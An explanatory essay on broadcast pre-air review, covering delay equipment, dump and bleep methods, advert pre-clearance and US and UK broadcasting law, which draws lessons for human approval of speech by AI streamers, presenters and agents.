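# Broadcast pre-air review and what it teaches about human approval of AI speech

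## What is pre-air review, and where does AI speech need something like it?

Pre-air review is any check that a person or machine makes on broadcast material before the audience receives it. At the Academy Awards, the reviewers sit in a trailer at the venue and wear headphones that play the live stage sound in the left ear and the same sound seven seconds later in the right. Steve Venezia of Dolby, who had worked on the show since 2002, explained in Connecticut Public's *How 'Oscars' Screens The Salty Moments* (2016) that the staff use the left ear to hear what they need to cut and the right to check whether they cut it.

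The seven seconds are a broadcast delay, a fixed interval between an event and its transmission. Delays can last several hours, though the long ones are mostly for time zones and scheduling. A delay operator watches or listens ahead of the audience and can mute a word, blur a picture or dump, which means deleting the delayed material so that it never airs. In Atlas Obscura's *How ‘Live’ is Live TV?*, Joe Snelson, a former president of the Society of Broadcast Engineers, says the job might go to a production person who knows the station's policies and is "quick on the switch", and that the station would most likely set the length of its delay to suit that person's reaction time. Stations usually use a delay to catch bad language, which is a worry partly because, as EBSCO's *Tape-Delay Broadcasting* points out, children may be listening with no parent in the room.

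The operators at the Oscars belong to the network's standards and practices group, which applies the broadcaster's content rules. American networks mostly use that name, British broadcasters say "editorial policy" or "compliance", and many writers and producers say "censors". According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Standards and Practices*, the American departments have historically reviewed everything except news, including sport and commercials, for factual claims and legal compliance as well as taste. The delay is the best-known part of this work, but much of it happens long before anyone goes on air, and a broadcaster that relied on the delay alone would leave most of the work to the operator of the delay.

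### Before, during and after the broadcast

A broadcaster can assess the risk before an event, screen the speech during it, and repair the damage afterwards. Channel 4's *Producers Handbook*, the British broadcaster's rules for programme makers (since renamed 4Compliance), covers all three stages for live programmes and gives the most space to the first.

Under those rules, a commissioning editor, the executive who orders a programme and answers for it, takes legal advice early, picks presenters who can handle a live show, and makes sure that a lawyer briefs the production team. The programme then generally gets its own written guidance notes. Someone must also brief the guests. The handbook's example is a band that needs to be told not to swear before the 9 p.m. watershed, after which British television may carry more adult material. Difficult subjects and guests go to a more senior editor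 in advance, and the legal department decides whether the show needs a lawyer in attendance, on a dedicated phone line or merely on call. *Offensive language on radio*, guidance published in 2011 by the UK regulator Ofcom, makes similar suggestions for radio stations. A station that expects trouble could estimate how likely an artist is to swear, then warn the artist and their representatives beforehand, and again just before the performance if necessary.

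Channel 4 wants a commissioning editor or a deputy there in person while the show is on air. In exceptional circumstances that editor may watch from elsewhere with a phone line open, and the rule exempts live sport and premium-rate quiz programmes. The producer, the lawyer, the editor and the studio floor must all be able to reach one another, and if the presenter won't have an earpiece, the team must set up another system. A lawyer who spots a libel can do little about it without a way to reach the person who is talking. If a programme is to run slightly behind real time, the handbook also requires the commissioning editor to check that there are enough time and resources to make the cuts.

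Some speech gets past review, and audiences seem to know it. Ofcom's 2010 research found that radio broadcasters have difficulty preventing offensive language in live programmes, and that listeners expect quick action and an apology when it happens. Under Channel 4's rules, if one of the strongest words airs before the watershed, the presenter must apologise at the earliest opportunity. If the presenter does not, an announcer must do it immediately after the programme. For libel, the rules have the programme lawyer direct the response, which may be an apology, and the presenters must not refer to the remark again.

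The third stage also includes takedown, the removal of material after the audience has had access to it. A broadcaster can't recall what it has already transmitted, so takedown means editing the repeats and the online copy. Channel 4 wants its staff to make urgent contact about its "+1" channel, its catch-up channel 4Seven and its online service All4. The "+1" channel carries the same schedule an hour later, so a remark will be broadcast again unless someone edits it out first.

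### Interception and pre-clearance

Screening before transmission comes in two forms, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

Radio phone-ins use interception, which means that speech airs unless someone stops it in time. In the usual set-up, as described by cs4fn, a computing magazine for schools, the station delays the caller's voice by around seven seconds. If the caller says something inappropriate, someone presses the dump button to silence them. Pressing the button also uses up the delay, so the show is truly live until the equipment has built up another seven seconds.

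Broadcasters intercepted speech before the broadcast delay existed. The Museum of Broadcast Communications traces the practice to 1921, when radio engineers had instructions to use an emergency switch if a performer or guest strayed into unsuitable language or topics. Without a delay, the switch could cut a speaker off only after the audience had heard the start of the offending remark.

Television adverts go through pre-clearance, which means that an advert does not run unless someone approves it first. RTÉ (2026), Ireland's public broadcaster, asks advertisers for a script and storyboard, with evidence for any claims, at least three days before the deadline for submitting the advert itself. Production can begin only after RTÉ's clearance committee has approved the script in writing. That approval does not cover what the actors and editors later make of the script, so the finished advert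 goes back for a second check, with its exact timings, legal text and voiceovers in place.

British television adverts follow a similar route. Under Clearcast's *Clearance Process*, a script gets a verdict in about three working days, or longer if a technical claim has to go to an outside consultant. Clearcast strongly recommends a rough-cut review but does not require one, then checks the final version. It tells advertisers to allow at least two weeks for the whole process. The ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, says Clearcast pre-clears tens of thousands of adverts a year.

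Programmes go through pre-clearance too, where a broadcaster thinks the risk justifies it. Channel 4 requires a written referral to two senior executives, and their approval, before it broadcasts the one swear word that the rules single out as the most likely to offend. The American networks once went much further. In 1985, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, standards staff reviewed every episode of every series, first as a script and again at the recording. As networks changed owners, cable competitors arrived and regulation loosened, the staff stopped reviewing every episode of established series.

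Everything airs if a delay operator stops paying attention, but material that needs a clearance committee's approval is blocked if the committee stops work. Even when reviewers are working, both forms of review can produce misses, in which a reviewer lets a violation through, and false stops, in which a reviewer blocks acceptable speech. Broadcasters publish almost no rates for either error. One way to measure misses is a seeded test, in which someone secretly places a known violation in the review queue and checks whether the reviewers catch it.

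Seeded tests are particularly useful against habituation, in which reviewers check items less carefully as they approve more of them without incident. Habituation is hard to see from outside because the records look the same whether a reviewer spent ten minutes on an item or approved it without reading it.

"Human approval" of what an AI system writes usually means pre-clearance. An agent is an AI system that acts over several steps, and the agents that matter here are those that speak or post to the public. Typically, the agent drafts a message, the software shows it to a person, and the message goes out only if that person approves it. This is much closer to clearing an advert script than to the better-known seven-second delay. The AI equivalent of the delay is a moderator who sees an agent's output slightly before the audience does and can mute it. Both arrangements give a person some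 control, but a company that promises approval and provides only a mute button is delivering less than it promised.

### Where AI now speaks to an audience

A live public channel is a stream, broadcast, chat or feed where speech reaches an audience within seconds or minutes. AI systems already speak in several kinds of live public channel, some with large audiences.

Virtual streamers are probably the most popular. These are animated characters that broadcast on sites such as Twitch. Most have a human performer behind them, but some now run on a language model. The best known of those is Neuro-sama, made by a programmer who goes by vedal987. In early January 2026 it had more paying subscribers than any other channel on Twitch, according to Tubefilter's *An AI is now the most subscribed to “streamer” on Twitch* (2026). TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* reports more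 than 160,000 active subscribers, compared with around 74,000 for Jynxzi, the top human streamer.

In September 2026, the streamer N3on announced that he had done his last stream "as a human being" and that an AI version of him, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would broadcast on the site Kick without end. He wrote that he was going to bed and added, "don't make me do anything that can jail me." *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that he then answered the backlash by saying that "it's not AI", so it is unclear what viewers were watching. The announcement still illustrates the problem, because it advertised a channel that would go on speaking in a real person's name while he slept, and his request suggests he had some idea of what could go wrong.

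Radio also has AI presenters. RadioToday's *Ruislip Live launches with eight virtual presenters* (2026) covers an online station that went on air in November and serves a suburb of London. Its AI presenters fill the gaps between songs, 24 hours a day, with local weather, events and community information. The founder, Paul Jolly, also directs a local audiology clinic, which sponsors the station. A service like this seems very unlikely to have an American-style standards department, and the low cost of AI presenters is presumably part of what makes it possible.

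At the American broadcaster Entravision, an AI-generated personality named Coyotec co-hosts *Al Aire y Sin Permiso* ("On the Air and Without Permission") with a human, GeeGee Guzman. The company credits the show with drawing in younger Latino men, according to Jacobson (2026), in *Entravision*. Having a human co-host makes some difference to review, because if Coyotec says something offensive, Guzman can at least challenge the remark or apologise for it promptly, as Ofcom recommends British presenters do when a guest misbehaves. At Ruislip Live, the presenter who would have to do this is also virtual.

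Other AI speech reaches the public as text. Some chatbots reply publicly on social media. On X, for instance, users can tag Grok in a thread, and its answer appears there for everyone to read. Agents with access to an email or social media account can also post, or write to strangers, as one step in a longer task. An email to one person is hardly public, but the approval step works the same way, and the sender cannot count on being able to recall the message.

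These settings leave very different amounts of time for a check. A model could write a radio link about tomorrow's weather hours ahead, leaving a person plenty of time to read it. A virtual streamer talking with its viewers has only a few seconds before the pause becomes awkward, so it can't wait three days as RTÉ can. The amount of material to check also differs. The Oscars take up one evening a year and have a dedicated team in the trailer, while Ruislip Live broadcasts continuously.

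The speaker is different too. Broadcasters wrote their rules for people, whom a lawyer can brief before the show and a producer can reach through an earpiece. A guest may also worry that swearing on air will hurt their career. Broadcasters have about seventy years of experience using a delay to screen such people, including many failures. Which parts of that experience still apply when the speaker is a model?

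## How does a broadcast delay work?

Delay equipment records a programme while playing out what it recorded a few seconds earlier, so the show never stops. It sits between the studio and the transmitter, according to matthew.media's short guide to the dump button. The presenter and the caller therefore talk to each other with no lag, and only the audience hears the programme late.

### From tape to memory

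The first system of this kind seems to have been at WKAP, a radio station in Allentown, Pennsylvania. WKAP started a phone-in show named *Open Mic* in 1952, and its chief engineer, C. Frank Cordaro, put an extra playback head far enough past the recording head that the tape took six seconds to reach it. Listeners heard the sound from the playback head.

Stations used the delay partly to guard against bad language and partly to make phone-ins legal. At the time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, did not let stations air a live telephone conversation, but it did let them play a tape of one if the caller heard a beep every 15 seconds to signal the recording. Holding a live call on tape for six seconds made it a recorded one.

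Other stations built similar machines during the 1950s. In Radio World's *Talk Radio*, Ed Harvey, who hosted an early phone-in at WCAU in Philadelphia, describes using one. WCAU's tape ran at 7.5 inches per second, which gave Harvey 3.5 seconds to take in what a caller had said, decide whether it was acceptable ("damn" and "hell" were not), and react. His "Panic Button" cut off the tape and the telephone, and listeners heard a few seconds of dead air, usually followed by a brief explanation. Once the offending words had passed the playback head, an engineer reset the delay.

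After an incident on a show with the coach of the Philadelphia Eagles, WCAU's engineers halved the speed of the tape, which doubled the delay to seven seconds. The heads were presumably still about 26 inches apart.

That distance was the main weakness of tape. A bad word had to travel the full length of the path before the programme could resume, so the station had to cover the gap. According to the equipment maker Eventide, that was the purpose of the bleep, or of the short jingle that some stations played instead. The interruption annoyed listeners, who knew something had been cut. But the tape was still running seven seconds behind when it ended, so the host could take another call immediately with full protection.

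In 1977 Eventide replaced the tape with memory chips. Its BD955 had eight boards that each stored 0.8 seconds of sound, for a total of 6.4 seconds, which the company describes as enough for a string of swear words or even "a brief slander". The unit wrote new sound at one memory address and read old sound from another, and its dump button instantly brought the two together. This removed the offending words, and the programme carried on from the present moment with no bleep, but the delay was now zero.

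### A dump, second by second

Suppose a station has a seven-second delay. A caller swears at second 0, and the operator presses the button at second 3. At that moment the audience is hearing what the caller said at second -4, and the memory holds everything since then. A full dump deletes all of it, so the audience hears the caller jump from the words spoken at second -4 to those spoken at second 3. People may not notice if the cut falls in a convenient place.

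The dump removed seven seconds of speech to get rid of one word. The four seconds before the caller swore were harmless, but the dump removed them too because they were still in the memory.

If the caller swears again at second 4, the audience hears it immediately and the operator can only cut the caller off. The unit can rebuild the delay by playing the programme slightly slower than the presenter and caller are speaking. At 10% below normal speed, it plays 0.9 seconds of speech each second and stores the remaining 0.1 seconds in memory, so seven seconds of delay takes 70 seconds to build.

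| Clock | What the audience is hearing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Second 0: the caller swears | Words spoken at second -7 | 7 seconds |
| Second 3: just before the dump | Words spoken at second -4 | 7 seconds |
| Second 3: just after the dump | Words spoken at second 3 | None |
| Second 33 | Words spoken at second 30 | 3 seconds |
| Second 73 | Words spoken at second 66 | 7 seconds |

The operator must hear the words, decide and press the button before the delay runs out. Rebuilding the delay then takes its full length divided by the slowing rate, here 7 ÷ 0.1, or 70 seconds.

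Protection returns gradually after a dump. For the first half minute, an operator who needs three seconds to react is of little use, because the delay is still shorter than that. The risk is probably also higher than usual during this time, because a caller who has just sworn, or a guest in the middle of an argument, is more likely than most people to swear again.

The first rule is also stricter than it seems, because an operator can't object to speech until it has become objectionable. A swear word takes a fraction of a second, but a libel may take a whole sentence. If that sentence lasts five seconds, the operator of a seven-second delay has two seconds left to act before its opening words go out. Eventide's *BD600+ Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual* (2017) relates the minimum safe delay to both the operator's reaction time and the complexity of the offending speech.

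### Smaller dumps

Newer units can delete only part of the delayed audio. With its factory settings, the BD600+ holds eight seconds and a dump removes the latest four, so the station still has a four-second delay and can dump again.

Deleting only part of the delay leaves the operator less time to catch a swear word with one press. Suppose the station in the example sets its seven-second delay to delete four seconds at a time. If the operator presses the button at second 3, the dump removes everything from second -1 to second 3, including the swear word at second 0. Three seconds of delay remain, and at 10% slow the other four take 40 seconds to rebuild, compared with 70 seconds after a full dump. But if the operator presses at second 5, the dump removes only seconds 1 to 5. The swear word is still in the memory and will air at second 7 unless the operator realises this and presses again.

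The problem grows with longer delays. Eventide's *The New Standard for Protection*, the product page for the same unit, gives the example of an 80-second delay that deletes eight seconds at a time. After one dump, the station still has 72 seconds of protection, which is an advantage if the operator reacts quickly. But an operator who thinks for 20 seconds must press the button three times to reach the offending words, and the programme loses 24 seconds.

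### Rebuilding the delay

The BD955 rebuilt its delay by detecting and lengthening the gaps of a few milliseconds that most people leave between words and sentences. At sensible settings, the speaker seemed to be talking a bit slowly, but Eventide admits that at aggressive settings he might sound drunk. A few presenters barely paused, and the company calibrated the product on recordings of one of them, the New York disc jockey Alison Steele.

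Its successor, the BD980 of about 1986, compared the sound with shifted copies of itself to find places where a small repeat would be hard to hear. It could also search ahead through stored sound that had not yet aired, which gave it more places to choose from.

A station can rebuild its delay faster if it accepts more distortion. On one current range, engineers can cap the change of speed at anything from 5% to 20%, according to Telos Alliance's *25-Seven Program Delay Manager Control Menu*. Rebuilding a seven-second delay would take 140 seconds at 5% and 35 seconds at 20%. By default, the BD600+ takes about 120 seconds to build eight seconds of delay, a slowing of just under 7%. The manufacturer 25-Seven says in its *Program Length Manager Manual* (2013) that most listeners can't detect a 10% change with most material. It was selling the equipment, so this is weaker evidence than a listening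 test, but it suggests that the 10% in the example is realistic.

The manufacturers give different advice about music. The *PDM II User Manual*, for a newer unit in the 25-Seven range, says that heavily produced music hides a fast rebuild better than speech does. Eventide tells stations to allow more time for music, or for several people talking. The advice probably differs because the units work differently. Music has few pauses to stretch, which is more of a problem for a unit that relies on pauses than for one that slows everything down.

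A station that needs the delay quickly can use filler instead. The unit plays a stored jingle while the presenter keeps talking, holds the presenter's words in memory, and broadcasts them when the jingle ends. Seven seconds of jingle builds seven seconds of delay, which is ten times faster than slowing playback by 10%, but it interrupts the programme and listeners may guess why. The unit can also mute its output while the memory fills, though a station will usually want to play something from another source over the gap. The "panic" button on the BD600+ combines filler with a full dump, emptying the memory and playing a jingle while it refills. Eventide intends this partly for when something goes wrong before the delay has rebuilt.

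### When there is no delay

Even if nobody swears, a programme lacks a full delay at first, because it normally starts live, perhaps straight after a network news bulletin, and has to build the delay from nothing. The presenter can use this time for an opening monologue. Stations can also build the delay before the show goes out. 25-Seven Systems' *Program Delay Manager Version 2.3 Manual* (2013) describes a countdown that shows presenters when the delay memory will be full.

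At the end of the programme, the station has to get back to real time for the next bulletin. It can speed up playback, but then the protection shrinks while people are still talking. Or it can stop recording and play out what is left in memory, which is safer, but the presenter has to finish early by the length of the delay.

On the BD600+, the dump button lights up only when the delay has reached a safe length, four seconds by default. The signal that lights the button can also control a relay that keeps callers off the air until then. This seems a particularly good safeguard, because nobody has to remember that the last dump was 20 seconds ago.

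If the BD600+ or the PDM II loses power, it connects its input directly to its output, and the programme continues with no delay. The manufacturers evidently expect most stations to prefer an unprotected programme to silence.

### Muting, bleeping, blurring and cutting away

Unlike dumping, which removes a stretch of the programme, the other methods cover up words and leave the delay intact. Muting a word leaves a short silence in its place, and bleeping it substitutes a tone. The PDM II's "OverKill" mode plays a recorded file over the objectionable words, in effect a return to the jingle of the tape era. For a programme with a difficult guest, that may be a better choice than a seamless dump.

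A mute is harder to time than a dump, which the operator only has to trigger before the word leaves the memory. To mute a word, the operator has to silence it as it leaves, several seconds after first hearing it, so the staff at the Oscars need the delayed sound as well as the live sound.

Radio units also have a "cough" or "sneeze" button, which stops new sound from entering the memory while someone holds it down. The audience keeps hearing what is already stored, so the cough leaves no gap, but holding the button uses up some of the delay. The button is only useful for noises that people can anticipate.

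Television needs a way to hide pictures as well. An operator can blur them or cut to a safe picture, usually a wide shot from another camera. Evertz's *HDSD9545DLY-PRO Profanity Bypass Delay System Instruction Manual* (2011) describes a unit that does both. It typically delays the main and safe pictures by the same amount, because otherwise a cut to the wide shot would jump forward in time and no longer match the sound. The two pictures share the unit's memory, so a standard unit, which stores 24 seconds, can normally delay each by no more than 12 seconds.

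The operator holds down a button for as long as the offensive material lasts. The unit waits for the length of the delay, minus an allowance for the operator's reaction time, then switches pictures just as the material is about to air. By default, the delay is four seconds and the allowance is one second, so the switch comes three seconds after the press. If the operator took two seconds to react, the switch comes a second late and the audience sees the first second of the offensive material. A longer allowance avoids this but hides some harmless pictures. Engineers can also set a button to switch immediately.

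Sound and picture need separate protection because either can be offensive without the other. Evertz describes an operator who wants to block something unacceptable in the picture but keep the sound, and the unit can assign different buttons to the picture, the sound or both. During the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, CBS had a five-second delay on the sound but none on the picture, according to the court opinion in *CBS v. FCC Wardrobe Malfunction Case* (2015), and Janet Jackson's bare breast was on screen for nine-sixteenths of a second. A milder but common problem is that viewers can often lip-read a word the operator has muted, so some broadcasters also blur the speaker's mouth.

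### Seconds, minutes and hours

A delay of a few seconds gives an operator no time to ask anyone or listen again, so the decision has to be one that a single person can make almost by reflex. But the programme keeps nearly all of its contact with the audience, because someone who rings in response to a remark is only a few seconds behind the conversation. Callers have to turn their radios down, or they would hear themselves seven seconds late, and WCAU's engineers arranged for people on hold to hear the programme over the telephone.

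A delay of a minute or more leaves time for a discussion. The BD600+ can hold 80 seconds, and the Evertz unit, with extra memory, can hold four minutes of standard-definition video. Channel 4's lawyer, on a dedicated phone line, might be able to hear a description of a remark and give an opinion before the remark airs. But a dump at the end of that discussion removes everything since the remark, which could be a minute of good material, so a station that wants to deliberate should also have a way to cover up just a few words. After a dump to zero, rebuilding an 80-second delay takes more than 13 minutes with the program slowed by 10%.

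Longer delays also make it harder to interact with the audience. If a presenter asks a question, listeners hear it only after the delay, and then they need time to call or type an answer. A seven-second delay is tolerable, but after 80 seconds the presenter will probably have moved on to something else. The same would be true of a streamer reading a chat, or of an AI system whose output sits in a buffer.

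A delay of several hours gives staff time to edit. They can watch a scene twice, take legal advice, remove a single word from a sentence, and hold the programme back until somebody has approved it. American networks have often had this opportunity with live shows that they broadcast hours later on the West Coast. Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show has not regularly gone out live since April 2004, when the censors failed to keep up with a guest's swearing. However, a delay this long prevents the audience from taking part, for example by phoning in, and viewers in the west may already have read about the best moments online.

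## What does the law demand of those who put live speech before the public?

American law bans certain speech from the air but does not require stations to use a broadcast delay. Each station decides how to keep that speech off. Broadcasters also have their own reasons to screen. Fox used a delay on live entertainment even after 10 p.m., when the ban on indecency does not apply, according to the FCC's *Complaints Regarding Various Television Broadcasts* (2006).

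### What American stations may not air

Under section 1464 of the US criminal code, anyone who utters "obscene, indecent, or profane language" by radio, which includes broadcast television, can go to prison for up to two years. In practice the FCC enforces the ban with fines, which, according to Next TV's *FCC Upholds Viacom Indecency Settlement*, fall on individual stations rather than on the network that made the programme. The FCC's rule forbids obscene material at any time and indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., according to the law firm Pillsbury's newsletter *FCC Enforcement Monitor July 2025* (2025).

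To count as indecent, material must describe or show sexual or excretory organs or activities and be "patently offensive" by current broadcasting standards. The FCC mainly considers how explicit the material is, whether it dwells on the subject, and whether it panders to the audience or is meant to shock.

The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), after a New York radio station played a George Carlin monologue full of swear words in the afternoon. The justices gave two main reasons for protecting broadcasters less than other speakers, as the FCC later recounted in a court brief. Broadcasts reach people at home, where anyone who tunes in late misses the warning, and children can understand them before they can read. The justices rejected the argument that an offended listener could just switch off, comparing it to telling an assault victim to run away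 after the first blow.

For several years the FCC acted only against the seven words in Carlin's routine. It dropped the list in 1987 because a broadcaster could avoid all seven and still be just as explicit. But it suggested that a swear word used only for emphasis would have to be deliberate and repeated to break the rule.

That changed after Bono, the singer of U2, used the F-word live on NBC at the Golden Globes in 2003. FCC staff initially decided that the remark was not indecent. In March 2004 the commissioners overruled them and announced that a single use could be indecent. They later argued that if isolated words were exempt, a station could broadcast swear words all day as long as it aired them one at a time. A delay operator who caught nine swear words out of ten had previously done well, but under the new policy the one that got through could be a violation.

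Fox challenged the policy after the FCC ruled against two of its live awards shows, in which Cher (2002) and Nicole Richie (2003) swore, though the FCC had not fined the network. In 2007 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, held that the FCC had not properly explained its change of policy. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2009, in *FCC v. Fox*, but did not decide whether the policy was constitutional. The Second Circuit then struck the policy down in 2010 as too vague.

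In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled for Fox on a much narrower ground, because when the two shows aired the FCC had not yet given broadcasters fair notice that one word could break the rule. The justices again did not decide whether the policy violated free speech rights, and they left it in place.

The courts treated the FCC's $550,000 fine against CBS for the Super Bowl halftime show similarly. The Third Circuit, another appeals court, threw out the fine in 2008. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in 2009, and it threw out the fine again in 2011. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012, but Chief Justice John Roberts warned that broadcasters could no longer defend a word or image on the grounds that it was brief. The FCC has said since 2013 that it concentrates on egregious cases, but it could still act against a single word, and a station would now find it hard to argue that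 it had no warning.

### Does it help to have tried?

Fox had a five-second delay and an operator at both awards shows, and argued that it was unfair to blame the network for live, unscripted remarks. The FCC partly agreed, accepting that no delay is foolproof, that operators make mistakes, and that it should consider this when choosing a penalty. It had also long recognised that a station might not deserve blame for offensive speech during live coverage of a public event.

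But the FCC decided that Fox's efforts had not been "diligent or reasonable". The same delay, with one operator, had failed at the same awards the year before, and Fox had not changed anything. The script also gave Richie euphemisms to read, which made her more likely to say the real words instead. Fox knew that she swore, because it had just broadcast three episodes of her reality show and had bleeped her at least nine times in them. It did not claim to have warned her before she went on stage.

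The FCC thought a longer delay would have made very little difference to viewers. Digital television already reached them at least three seconds late, and Fox showed the awards one hour late in the Mountain time zone and three hours late in the Pacific. Of 32 awards shows the networks had described to the FCC, only the Oscars went out live across the country. The FCC doubted that anyone would mind learning the winner of a pop award ten seconds later. It limited this reasoning to entertainment and said it would be much more cautious about news.

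Two older cases cited in the same order suggest how the FCC thinks about fault. In 1993 it told a San Francisco broadcaster that being live was no excuse when common screening techniques could remove the element of surprise. In 1994 it rejected a similar excuse from a station in Muscatine, Iowa, that had put a caller on air without a delay even though it suspected he was the one who had told an objectionable joke eight minutes earlier.

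This is close to ordinary negligence. A broadcaster can lose its excuse if it could have foreseen the problem and had a cheap way to prevent it. By that measure, the most damaging fact about Fox's delay was that it had already failed a year earlier. A first failure might be bad luck, but after it the broadcaster knows that its system does not work.

Fox Television Stations went further in its reply brief to the Second Circuit, arguing that nobody can violate Section 1464 without knowledge or intent because it is a criminal statute. Fox said the FCC therefore had to examine the company's state of mind before finding any violation, whether or not it imposed a fine. The FCC replied that it was only giving guidance about which words were indecent, and that intent did not matter when it was not punishing anyone. For fines, it cited a separate law that covers "willful or repeated" violations. The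 Communications Act defines a willful act as a deliberate one, even if the person did not mean to break the law.

If Fox was right, an honest attempt to block a word would presumably be a complete defence, but in the FCC's view it could only reduce the penalty. The Supreme Court's two rulings did not settle the point because they dealt with other questions.

If the law required actual knowledge, a station that never listened ahead might be safer legally than one with a careful operator, because it would never know a swear word was coming. The Third Circuit's 2008 opinion in the CBS case offered a way around this problem by treating recklessness as sufficient. A station that ran a well-staffed delay and missed a word would probably not be reckless, but one that left its delay switched off during a risky show might be.

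### What Clear Channel and Viacom promised

The FCC does not normally tell stations how to screen, but in 2004 it approved some detailed rules in settlements with large broadcasters. Clear Channel, which had about 1,200 radio stations, paid $1.75 million that June to end a group of indecency cases, more than double the $797,500 in fines it faced. It also admitted that some of its broadcasts had been indecent. In return, the FCC cancelled the fines and dismissed the outstanding complaints.

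The FCC's *Clear Channel Communications, Inc* (2004) includes the company's compliance plan, which was to last three years:

- Clear Channel had to train its presenters, and everyone else with a significant role in programming decisions, within 30 days. They then needed a refresher at least once a year.
- If the FCC proposed a fine, the company had to suspend the employees responsible and investigate. They could return only after more training, and after satisfying managers that they understood the rules.
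- A presenter who returned to the air had to work with a delay of up to five minutes, so that a "program monitor" could interrupt the broadcast.
- If the FCC's decision became final, the company had to dismiss the employees without delay.

The suspension came before anyone had finally decided whether the broadcast broke the rule. The plan covered people "accused of airing" indecent material as well as those who chose to air it, which could arguably include a delay operator who missed a word. Such an operator would have good reason to press the button early.

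The five-minute delay, which would have made a normal phone-in impossible, was a condition only for presenters who had already been in trouble.

Emmis, another radio company, signed an identical plan in August, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Viacom, which owned CBS, settled for $3.5 million in November. It agreed to similar training and suspensions but only had to consider dismissing offenders. Next TV's *Viacom Fined, OKs Delay* reported that it also had to install delay equipment at all its radio and television stations within 30 days, for "problematic live programming". The settlement did not cover the Super Bowl fine. In the FCC (2004) announcement, Commissioner Kevin Martin worried that the milder terms would deter Viacom less and were unfair to the companies that had signed stricter ones.

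It isn't clear that the plans worked. In a statement on the Clear Channel settlement, one FCC (2004) commissioner recalled that the radio company Infinity had adopted a similar plan in 1995 and had since received more fines than any other company except Clear Channel. But the FCC issued no indecency fines in the early part of 2005, its longest pause since 2001. The Center for Public Integrity thought the settlements were the most likely reason. The FCC was also short two commissioners and had a new chairman, however, so the pause is weak evidence that stations were airing less indecency.

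Next TV's *FCC To CBS* reported that the FCC followed up on the paperwork after proposing a fine in 2006 over an episode of the drama *Without a Trace*. It asked CBS whether the company or its station KUTV had investigated and whether they had suspended anyone. Those questions are much easier to answer than whether the staff now listened more carefully.

### Fines and licences in 2026

When Clear Channel settled, the FCC could fine a station at most a few tens of thousands of dollars for an indecent broadcast. By 2005 the limit was $32,500, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said it was cheaper to pay than to fight. Congress raised the limit to $325,000 in 2006, and the FCC (2007) wrote the increase into its rules.

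Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to $508,373 per violation and the ceiling for a continuing violation to $4,692,668, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FCC (2026) is still using the 2025 amounts because they were not adjusted in 2026.

The FCC can fine each station separately, so a single network programme can lead to many fines. In 2004 it proposed fines totalling $1.2 million against 169 Fox stations over the reality show *Married by America*, or about $7,000 each. At today's maximum, the same number of stations could in theory face $86 million. The FCC is very unlikely to ask for anything close to that, but even a remote chance of it makes the cost of hiring a second delay operator seem small.

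The government may find it harder to collect a fine than to impose one. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1, in a case brought by AT&T and Verizon, that the FCC can issue fines without a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports the justices' reasoning that a fine is only the agency's view and that the company need not pay it immediately. *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (Coats, 2026) explains for radio stations that a company that refuses to pay can have a jury trial before the government collects the money. The trial starts afresh, so a station could presumably ask the jury to consider its good delay and careful operator.

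Recent indecency cases involve images as well as speech. In July 2025 the owner of a group of television stations agreed to pay $222,500 because pornography had appeared on a monitor in the background of a 6 p.m. newscast. An operator listening for swear words would have missed the incident, which Pillsbury describes as a hack.

The more serious pressure on the large networks in 2026 concerns licences. The FCC, chaired by Brendan Carr, began an unusual early review of ABC stations' licences. In October, ABC's lawyer told a federal judge that the review was already affecting editorial decisions before the midterm elections (PBS News, *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech*, 2026). In November, an appeals court issued an injunction against the review (Butts, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, 2026).

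Some broadcasters aired election polls that their supposed pollster, Wedgewood Polls, said were fabricated. Carr also accused these broadcasters of ignoring basic journalistic ethics (Rowe, 2026, *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*). A seven-second delay does not protect against that kind of mistake, so the newsroom has to check a poll before the programme.

### Britain asks about context

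British broadcasters must follow Ofcom's Broadcasting Code. It bans the most offensive language on television before the 9 p.m. watershed, and on radio when children are particularly likely to be listening. For most other offensive material, the main test is whether the context justifies it. The Code also covers harm, fairness, privacy and impartiality, so a British compliance team has more to look for than an American delay operator.

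The broadcaster is responsible for everything it transmits, including what a guest says. Ofcom judges programmes only after they have gone out. Viewers of most channels can complain directly to Ofcom, but BBC viewers normally have to complain to the BBC first and can go to Ofcom if they are unhappy with the result. Ofcom can fine the BBC up to £250,000, and most commercial television channels up to £250,000 or 5% of revenue, whichever is greater.

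In Britain, Ofcom may treat a complaint as resolved if the broadcaster has already taken suitable steps, such as a quick apology. This probably helps explain why Channel 4's rules are so specific about who apologises and when.

The BBC adds its own checks before transmission. Under its guideline on harm and offence, producers who plan to include the strongest language must refer the plan to a senior editor. They are also expected to plan for the risks of live programmes, although a referral can't do much about unplanned language.

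Ofcom's latest research, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), indicates that judging context in a few seconds is difficult. Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults for the study and held 24 focus groups and 10 longer interviews. Participants rarely judged a word without also wanting to know who said it, why, and how it was broadcast.

Participants were generally more tolerant of swearing than of discriminatory language because they did not think swearing targeted a group. They also felt that society was becoming more relaxed about swearing and less relaxed about discrimination. They found swearing more acceptable after the watershed, but considered some racial terms harmful at any hour. They made more allowance for on-demand services, where people choose what to watch.

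This makes the traditional delay seem slightly out of date. Its operators have spent decades listening for swear words, which are easy to recognise and are now among the less serious problems, at least to British audiences. A racial slur may be just as easy to hear, but the operator might need to know whether the speaker is using it as abuse, quoting it or reclaiming it, which may not be clear until the end of the sentence.

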